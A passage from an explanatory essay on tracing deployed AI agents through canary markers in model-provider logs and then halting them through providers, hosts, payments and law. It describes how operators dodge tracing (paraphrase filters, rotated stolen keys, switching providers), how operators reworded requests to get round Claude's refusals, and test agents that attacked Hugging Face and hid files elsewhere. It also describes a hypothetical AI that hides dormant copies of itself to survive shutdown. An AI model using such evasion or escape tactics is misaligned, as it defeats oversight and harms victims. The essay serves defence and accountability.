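- The **operator** runs the agent and holds an account with the model provider.
- The **model provider** logs the text, time and account for each call.
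- The **victim** reports the harm.
- The **authority** places the marker and asks for the search. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation.

Suppose the social network acts as the authority in the kettle case:

1. Its staff send one of the 40 accounts a customer's question containing an invented order number, such as KX-4471-QD.
2. The agent's program passes the question to the model, so the number enters the provider's log. The staff note when the agent replies.
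3. They send the number to each large model provider, with a time window of perhaps two minutes on either side of the reply. The margin allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. It does not have to search its whole log, and it reveals nothing from unrelated sessions.
5. The provider that finds the number looks up the account. It can deal with the customer itself, as the next section describes, or release the account details through a legal process.

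This works when the agent accepts messages. If it only contacts other people, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next and leave markers there that trigger an alert when read. If the guess is wrong, the provider usually finds nothing, which wastes effort but doesn't implicate anyone.

A marker on a public page is riskier than one in a private message to the agent, and much weaker evidence, because it can turn up in the sessions of people who don't run the agent. Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the matplotlib case. If someone had planted a code on the agent's blog, it could have turned up in his sessions, and in those of journalists and curious readers.

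#### Exact text

An exact code works well if the operator isn't trying to avoid tracing. In experiments by Chocron and colleagues, a plain text search found every reference code they put into conversations. It also found every random identifier they planted in the web pages of hacking puzzles that an agent was trying to solve.

Ordinary software can lose the code before it reaches the model, for example by summarising a long page. When a language model extracted each page's text first, the eight types of visible marker that survived best still got through more than 60% of the time. Codes in visible text or filenames got through more often than codes hidden in a page's technical data.

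An operator who expects to be traced can have another program reword everything the agent reads. Doing this crudely makes the agent less effective. The puzzle-solving agent succeeded 46% of the time without a filter, 27% with one that removed anything resembling an identifier, and 9% with one that searched specifically for the markers. But a careful paraphrase can remove a code and keep the meaning, so tracing by exact text is unreliable against an operator determined to hide.

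#### Meaning

Alternatively, the authority can hide the marker in the meaning of a message. It lists ordinary properties, such as an anxious tone, a particular topic or a habit of answering questions with questions, then secretly picks several and writes a message that has all of them. The provider uses a classifier to look for sessions with enough of the chosen properties. An operator may know the whole list without knowing which properties the authority picked. Removing every listed property from incoming messages would also damage the agent's work. A scammer's agent, for example, needs to detect that its target is anxious.

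Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages and the puzzle-solving agent. The table gives their results with five chosen properties. In the "targeted rewriting" column, the operator knows the full list and rewrites every listed property it finds.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
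|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeated the method in most conversations. The method worked better on web pages because they repeat their subject in headings, menus and body text, so a rewrite tends to miss a mention. With nine chosen properties, however, the provider still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. Rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers, which would soon cause trouble for a scammer's agent.

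That result probably depended on a lenient threshold. The same setting found 100% of the conversations that nobody had rewritten, while a rule requiring four of the nine properties found 99.4%. A more lenient rule would also match more innocent sessions.

An operator could instead discard any message that contains a suspicious number of the listed properties, but ordinary messages contain them too. In one test, this strategy would have discarded 84% of unmarked conversations, and few scams could keep working after losing that many.

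The success rates may be somewhat too high because the marked web pages and puzzle sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find the properties. The conversations came from a small language model, and no model provider has reported trying the method on its own traffic.

### A million sessions at once

In a window with one million sessions, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 15,000 false matches, and the 10.6% rate for web pages would produce 106,000. A much stricter rule for conversations, requiring six of nine properties, cut the rate to 0.2% but found only 79% of the marked sessions, and it would still produce 2,000 false matches. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for staff to review, but 2,000 sessions are too many to review for a complaint about kettles.

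More properties would help a great deal if they occurred independently. Suppose that each property appears by chance in 5% of sessions and that a match requires all of them. The expected number of false matches is the number of sessions multiplied by 0.05 once for each property:

- Five properties: 1,000,000 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.3 false matches
- Six properties: 1,000,000 × 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.016 false matches

If the classifier recognises each property 95% of the time, requiring all five will find only 77% of marked sessions. Accepting any four would find more, but would raise the expected number of false matches from 0.3 to about 30.

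In practice, the properties are unlikely to be independent. An anxious customer is more likely than a calm one to mention a deadline, repeat a question and write in short sentences. A company might also run 10,000 support sessions from one template, so if one matches by chance, most of the others will too.

The puzzle experiment gives some idea of how large this effect can be. The classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 listed properties in an unmarked session, or about 22%. If the properties had occurred independently at that rate, about 0.003% of unmarked sessions would have matched all seven chosen properties. The actual figure was 1.8%, roughly 600 times higher. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only 150 sessions, and real traffic may be more varied than an agent working on the same 15 puzzles. But the difference is a good reason not to multiply the rates as if the properties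 were independent.

Chocron and colleagues chose properties by checking how often each appeared in 500 ordinary examples. An authority should also check how often the properties appear together. It could then repeat the test with a new message and a different selection of properties. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the 2,000 false matches would fall to about four. However, a company with 10,000 similar sessions might match both times.

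### Identifiers and registries

An authority can use a canary only after somebody has noticed the agent. With identifiers and registries, operators identify themselves before anything goes wrong. Wikipedia does this on a small scale by requiring each bot's page to name its operator. Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every running instance of an AI system could carry an ID, linked to information that would help people find out whom to contact if the instance malfunctioned.

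The ID does not have to reveal the operator's name to everyone. A registry could work like the one for car number plates, where anyone can note the number but only certain people can look up the owner. It could also forward complaints to the operator without revealing the operator's identity. If the matplotlib agent had carried such an ID, Shambaugh could have reached its operator on the first day.

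That operator seems to have been careless rather than criminal, and might have registered if GitHub had required it. A scammer would leave the ID off, copy someone else's, or register under a bought identity. Signed web requests make an ID much harder to copy but don't identify the customer.

An ID probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because an agent's conventional software attaches the ID to the requests it sends, and OpenAI's agents were using routes that OpenAI hadn't given them. A canary doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, and it doesn't require honest operators to identify themselves everywhere. Registration therefore suits accidents better, while canaries are more useful against operators who don't want to be found.

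### Who may ask for a search

People could misuse a system that identifies whoever read a particular text. A government could put a unique phrase in a banned document and ask model providers to name the operators of agents that had read it. A retailer could use a unique price to identify the owner of a price-comparison agent. A stalker could pretend to be a victim of harassment to obtain someone's name.

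Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate reason, limit how many each can make, and keep records for auditors. Staff would review a match before acting on it. These precautions are sensible, but a broad range of parties could make requests, including platforms and infrastructure companies as well as police. A platform has good reason to ask a provider to investigate an account, but it rarely needs the customer's name. Providers could accept such requests from platforms but release names only under a court order or similar legal process.

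The protocol also keeps each request secret from the operator. Secrecy makes sense during an investigation, since a warning would let the operator switch providers. But a customer wrongly matched to an agent could lose a service without learning why, so the provider should explain the decision afterwards and allow an appeal.

A correct match identifies only an account, which may not belong to the operator. If the operator is using a stolen key, the search leads to the key's owner. If the agent calls the model through a reseller, the model's developer may see only the reseller's account, and the reseller then has to search its own logs.

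#### How long to keep the logs

A provider can only search logs it has kept. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. A provider that deleted its logs after seven days would by then have lost those from before 13 July, which covered most of the attack. To search by meaning, the provider may also need to store the classifier's inputs for a while.

Keeping logs for longer is a serious risk, because they contain private conversations and company documents that hackers could steal or courts could demand. Some providers have agreed not to retain certain business customers' text at all, so they would have none of it to search after a session ends.

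A provider could reduce the conflict by preserving only the relevant few minutes of records as soon as it receives a credible request, while the authority establishes its right to an answer. US investigators seeking a court order can already require communications companies to preserve existing records for 90 days, but the rule may not cover model providers. Preservation would not have helped with the kettle campaign if the platform had taken a month to notice it, but the platform could have planted a new marker while the agent was still posting.

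### When the operator runs the model

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own machines. Such an agent has no account with a model provider, and the operator holds the only logs. While Hugging Face was responding to the break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. An attacker with similar hardware could run an agent the same way.

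If no participating provider finds the marker, the operator may be running the model privately or using a provider that didn't take part. The agent may also have missed the marker, or its software may have removed it. Investigators then have to use older methods, tracing the server rental, domain registration, phone numbers and payments. The kettle shop's owner could buy a computer and run an open-weight model on it, but would still need 40 phone verifications and a way to pay for them.

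## Halting a deployed agent at its source

Suppose a search of model providers' logs has led to the kettle shop's account, and billing records have then led to the shop's rented server. The agent is still posting. Several companies can each stop part of it, and the order in which they act affects what it does in the meantime.

### Eight steps

The steps below follow the usual order in computer security, where responders contain an attack, remove its cause and then restore normal service. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the same order to AI systems operating outside anyone's control.

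#### Preserve the evidence

The model provider copies the shop's prompts, the model's replies, the login addresses and the billing details, and the host copies the server's disk. The 40 accounts can keep publishing about 83 posts an hour during the copying. This delay is tolerable for a kettle campaign but not for a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

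The host can often stop an agent without delay by pausing its server. Most rented servers are virtual machines, which a host can freeze with their memory intact. A frozen machine can't post, and its memory may contain keys and instructions that the program never saved to disk and that would be lost if the machine were switched off.

This step fails when the provider has kept no records. It is the easiest step to undo, because the companies can delete their copies if the suspicion proves wrong.

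#### Revoke the agent's credentials

Each service cancels the passwords and tokens it issued, which stops the agent only on that service. A service that does this by mistake can issue new tokens within minutes, but other software using the old ones will fail until then.

The agent may also hold credentials that nobody meant to give it. Some attackers Anthropic investigated used stolen access to create new cloud keys and forge login sessions inside their victims' accounts, so they could keep their access after the victims cancelled the original keys. A service therefore has to find and cancel every credential created since the agent got in.

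The platform and the model provider should try to act at the same time, because an agent that is refused a login may try another route.

#### Suspend the model account

The model provider can cancel one API key or suspend the whole account. Suspending the account stops every model call billed to it, so the agent can't choose new actions unless its program has another model to call. The provider can lift a suspension as quickly as it imposed it.

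A provider cannot recall what its model has already produced. An operator in Bangladesh used Claude to write fake political news, and a separate script scheduled the videos on YouTube a month ahead through another company's automation service. Banning the operator's Claude accounts could not cancel those scheduled videos. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks, and such code can keep running without ChatGPT.

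When an attacker uses a stolen API key, suspending the account would punish the victim, so the provider should cancel the key and help its owner replace it. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on other people's keys, rotating them so that the activity blended in with the owners' traffic. In another case, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks.

#### Stop the program at the host

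Stopping an agent from outside is more reliable than instructing it to stop. The host can suspend the server without the owner's cooperation or any response from the program or the model. This stops everything running on the server, including scripts that make no model calls, but it doesn't cancel posts scheduled elsewhere.

Ending only the agent's program may not stop it for long, because servers often run a supervisor that restarts a crashed program within seconds, much as Coreflood came back after each reboot. The host also needs to know what else is on the machine, which might be the shop's website. The host can resume a server it has paused, but it needs a backup to recover one it has deleted. The step fails if the host ignores complaints or the operator is using hijacked computers.

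#### Freeze payments

A bank or card company can refuse charges from the model provider and the host, under its own fraud rules or a court order. This seldom stops an agent the same day, because the operator may have paid for a month of server time and bought model credit in advance. It is more useful for making it hard for the operator to bring the agent back.

Blocking two merchants does much less harm than freezing the card, which the owner may also use to buy inventory. Lifting a freeze doesn't undo the consequences of a missed payment to a supplier. Freezing the operator's card also doesn't stop model calls made with a stolen key, because the key's rightful owner is billed for them.

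#### Look for copies

An agent that calls a hosted model is easy to copy to another cheap server, because the copy needs only a program, some notes and a few keys, not the model's files. To find copies, the host can search for other machines under the same customer or payment card, and the model provider can search for accounts that send the same standing instructions.

These searches work when operators reuse something, such as an identifier or a request format. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one Claude account because the sites shared a technical identifier. The Bangladeshi operator spread the work over 29 accounts, but a single script requested it in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The known output of at least 1,500 headlines implies about 100 batches, or three or four per account. No single account needed to show heavy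 use, but a provider can search for the fixed format.

A search doesn't affect the agent, so nothing needs to be reversed, though staff may have to look at other customers' records. A search also can't prove that no copy exists. In July, OpenAI's test agents had stored files in an account at a third company, where neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face would have looked first.

#### Watch for a return

The companies share the server addresses, domain names and habits they found, and each watches for them on its own service. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built detection tools based on the operation's behaviour. Monitoring doesn't stop a campaign by itself, but it can shorten the next one. It fails if the operator changes both provider and method. It can also wrongly flag an innocent customer who inherits an old server address, so the companies should let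 their lists expire.

#### Decide on restoration

Gruetzemacher advises responders to remove the threat before they lift any containment measure, because otherwise the problem will return. He also suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. The kettle agent could restart with new keys and permission to draft posts but not publish them.

Restoring a backup may bring the problem back. A French-speaking hacktivist tampered with a victim's backups so that they would reinfect the restored system. Responders should rebuild from a backup older than the intrusion, if they can establish when it began.

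Each company decides whether to restore access to its own service, and the owner decides whether to restart the program. If a thief used the shop's key, the provider should restore the account the same day. The platform has no reason to return the 40 accounts if the owner ordered the fake testimonials. Restoring access too soon is only partly reversible, since responders can stop the agent again but can't undo what it did in between.

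### What happened after providers banned accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Russian operators used the first to help run the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America, as part of a campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Iranian operators used the second to write under the names of seven invented journalists, who placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rated the campaigns' impact at 5 and 4 on a six-point scale, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks score above 2.

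NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. These reports helped expose the operators because OpenAI could check the campaigns they described against public events. It found that the operators had taken credit for some events they didn't cause.

The bans probably hurt the Iranian operators more than the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, explains that the center's local staff, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of its published material themselves. They could continue without the banned accounts. The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT to polish articles until editors would accept them, though by the time of the bans their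 articles had already been appearing for 15 months.

After the bans became public, some of that work remained online. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, which has since removed their author pages. Posts by one invented author in the open community section of Daily Kos, a US news site, were still up when NPR published its story. OpenAI did not name the people behind either campaign. Both groups had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

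OpenAI found signs of a connection between the Russian accounts and Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations. Anthropic linked one of the accounts it banned to the same organisation. That account belonged to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a radio station. If both companies are right, each closed accounts belonging to one part of an organisation that was also using a competitor's model on another continent.

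Earlier cases also suggest that a ban seldom ends an operation. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports new bans against a Russian network that the company had exposed a year earlier. The network had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the use of several models as increasingly common. In August 2026, about six weeks before its report on the Social Research Center, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned Russian accounts promoting another supposed expert group, this one based in Israel.

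Model providers can sometimes act before a social network has anything to remove, because operators use models to plan campaigns and write material in advance. Anthropic found the Central African account after a tip from outside researchers. It used its own detection systems to find a Turkish company's election-manipulation platform, which controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia. Claude refused some of the company's requests, but the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform until Anthropic removed their account.

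Anthropic cannot track an operation once the material leaves Claude, and it defines early disruption loosely. It says it disrupted the network of 70 news sites run by a French advertising agency before the network built a real audience, but the sites published at least 8,913 articles. By September 2025 they were posting near-identical stories within minutes of one another, and the bans in Anthropic's report date from December at the earliest.

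Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans. Like a social network's removal count, that number doesn't show how many of the operators opened another account.

### Three ways to run the kettle agent

The shop could run its agent on a proprietary model through the model's developer. It could instead use an open-weight model through an inference company, which runs models for paying customers. Or it could run both the agent's program and an open-weight model on a computer at the shop.

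| Step | Proprietary hosted model | Rented open-weight model | Model on the shop's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Model provider, host, platform | Inference company, host, platform | Platform; the rest requires a search of the shop |
| Revoke credentials | Available | Available | Available |
| Suspend the model account | Available, but the owner can switch models | Available, but other companies may offer the same model | There is no account |
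| Stop the program | The host can do it | The host can do it | Only the owner, or authorities with legal power over the computer |
| Freeze payments | Model, server, phone numbers | Model, server, phone numbers | Phone numbers and network services |
| Look for copies | Model provider and host | The same, across more companies | Platforms can look for similar behaviour |
| Watch for a return | Model provider and platforms | Every inference company with the model, and platforms | Platforms |
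| Decide on restoration | Each company, for its own service | Each company, for its own service | The owner, except for platform accounts |

Suspending the account is much less effective against the second deployment in the table than against the first. If the program has keys for three inference companies that offer the same model, it can try the next one when the first refuses, and the agent resumes within seconds with the same model and instructions. Switching between proprietary models is also easy, but the owner may have to adjust the instructions because the new model behaves differently.

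In the second deployment, the developer that published the model can't stop the agent, because it doesn't have the shop as a customer and can't recall the model's files. The agent would lose access to the model only if every inference company that offers it refused the shop, and the shop could still register under another name.

Stopping the program at its host matters more in that case. The host can do this without knowing which model the program calls, so it works equally well in the first two deployments. The owner can move to another host, but that takes longer than trying the next key on a list, particularly if the agent's notes and logins were stored only on the frozen server.

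In the third deployment, nobody outside the shop directly controls the program. The shop's internet provider could cut the connection, but that would also disconnect the card reader, and the owner could reconnect the computer through a phone. A court could order the owner to stop or authorise the police to take the computer. Until then, the social network can keep removing accounts, which are cheap to replace, and the phone-verification vendors can refuse to serve the shop.

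The owner could also delete the logs. If the police seize the computer, the owner can buy another and download the model again. But a shop owner has a known name and address, so an anonymous operator with similar hardware would be much harder to stop.

### Proposals for larger emergencies

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes three capacities governments could use to stop dangerous AI work on a large scale: restricting the training of new models, restricting inference (the running of existing models) and restricting post-training, which changes a model after its main training. Only restricting inference can stop an agent that is already running. Restricting training and post-training limits what later agents will be able to do.

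They also grade how ready the technology is for each measure. Monitoring or restricting computers in data centres gets a "high" grade, meaning no technological hurdles remain. Control mechanisms built into chips and the monitoring of consumer computers both get a "low" grade, meaning there isn't even a working prototype. The grades are preliminary estimates rather than test results. They fit the kettle example fairly well, since the first two deployments run in data centres and the third does not.

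In an emergency, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the hardware that a rogue AI runs on, perhaps from its network address, and slowing its spread with strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job markets. They acknowledge that tracing might be effectively impossible. For an AI that has spread to many personal computers, they list last resorts to research, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, but they don't know whether these would work.

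Gruetzemacher matches the response to the cause. For accidents, such as trading agents that react to one another too quickly for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset easily. For an AI that deliberately resists control, he recommends that officials escalate by authorising stronger measures one at a time, keeping each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

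He divides these measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one facility. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, such as by closing cloud regions or parts of a network, and Class 2 shuts down infrastructure such as power on a wide scale. Officials should use a class only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measure would. The kettle campaign would not come close to meeting even his initial condition, that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

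Responders may not know whether an incident is an accident or the work of an adversary. For a week, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Gruetzemacher concedes that his framework doesn't cover how to distinguish accidents from adversaries, or how to detect and verify an incident.

His advice on failure is easier to apply to ordinary agents. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. A Wikipedia bot should likewise stop editing when its stop page won't load. Similarly, the kettle agent's model key could expire every hour unless a person or monitoring program renewed it.

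Gruetzemacher also warns about dormant copies. In his thought experiment, an AI splits its own files among thousands of home devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When reports suggest that governments are lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI. The scenario requires an AI that has obtained its own model files. The Bangladeshi operator's scheduled videos are a much simpler, real example of activity that can continue after a ban.

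Companies have banned real operators' accounts and revoked their credentials, and the US government used a stop command against Coreflood. Automatic shutdowns have also been used elsewhere, including in stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors. The other methods are largely hypothetical. Gruetzemacher says research is needed on "hunter/killer" AIs, which would search for rogue AIs, and "digital vermin", which would compete with rogue AIs for computing power.

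### Who may order a halt

#### Contracts

Most halts so far have relied on contracts. Model providers, hosts and platforms typically have terms that let them suspend customers who break their rules, without a court's permission. Sometimes the provider doesn't have to prove deception. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so location alone would have justified some of their bans.

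A company's contract with a customer gives it no power over another company's service. The social network can ask the model provider to stop the shop's kettle agent but can't require it to, and the provider can't make the host suspend the server. The shop's owner can stop all three services, so a court order against the owner may be slower than a ban but can cover the account, the model access and the server.

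#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to believe the system poses a risk. If a supplier believes its system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately.

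These duties are not yet in effect. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They wouldn't cover the kettle agent, because advertising kettles is not a high-risk use. The Act counts systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so the advocacy group's invented nurse might qualify shortly before a referendum.

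Article 79 separately lets national authorities order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system within at most 15 working days if the system breaks the Act and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fake kettle reviews would probably not meet that test. Even if they did, the agent could publish about 42,000 more posts during a three-week compliance period. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the supplier of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but a recall can't retrieve open-weight files that people have already downloaded.

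#### Proposals in the US Congress

Three major proposals were before members of Congress at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act began as a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong. Trahan has since revised it. It sets no binding federal safety standards.
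- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Blocking a model is a poor way to stop one agent. Blocking the model behind the kettle campaign would cut off everyone else who uses it, and the shop could switch to another model. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might be more effective, because a developer that has to pay for the damage an agent causes has a reason to suspend it quickly.

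### Fast halts and wrong ones

The longer a provider waits to be certain it has the right account, the more harm the agent can do, but acting on a weak suspicion will stop innocent customers. Suppose the provider thinks it has the right account with probability *p*, the agent does harm *H* per hour, and wrongly stopping an innocent customer does harm *W* per hour. Pausing the account is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*.

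If the provider is 90% certain, it should pause the account unless a wrongful stop would do more than nine times as much harm as the agent. If it is 10% certain, it should pause the account only if the agent would do more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the comparison explains why the same evidence might justify pausing an agent that is stealing passwords but not one that is posting favorable kettle reviews.

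The harm from wrongly stopping an agent grows with time. A bakery can probably manage for an hour without the agent that orders its flour, but not for a week. A provider can therefore reasonably pause an account on weaker evidence than it would need to close it, provided a person reviews the case within hours. Automatically suspending accounts after a log search would be reckless if the search returned 2,000 innocent sessions along with the right one.

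Providers can reduce the damage a shutdown causes by stopping as little as possible. If the kettle agent has its own key, cancelling that key leaves the shop's customer-service assistant running, whereas suspending the account stops both. People who depend on an agent, such as a blind person who uses one to handle mail, need another way to get help and retrieve their data while the provider investigates.

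Customers whose agents are shut down also need an explanation. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host customers' content, not just social networks, to give reasons, so a shop in the EU should get them from its server host. But the right to have a complaint heard under Article 20 applies only to online platforms, and a company that only answers model calls may fall outside both articles. Model providers should voluntarily give customers reasons and hear their complaints.

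Some people may request a halt in bad faith. A shop could send the provider a fabricated complaint about a competitor's agent, or a government could demand a halt to an opposition party's honest campaign. The Bangladeshi operation that Anthropic stopped favoured a party that was out of power. Anthropic had good evidence that the operation's stories were invented, and the operator had admitted this in writing, but an official could make the same accusation without any evidence. Government orders should therefore name a specific agent, give reasons, expire on a fixed date and be open to challenge in court. Providers should publish how many they receive and how many they refuse.

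If agents disconnect whenever they can't reach the system that authorises them, an attacker can stop thousands of them by taking that system offline. That risk is acceptable for agents that post advertisements, but an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders should hand its work to staff before it disconnects, and the hospital needs to have rehearsed the handover.
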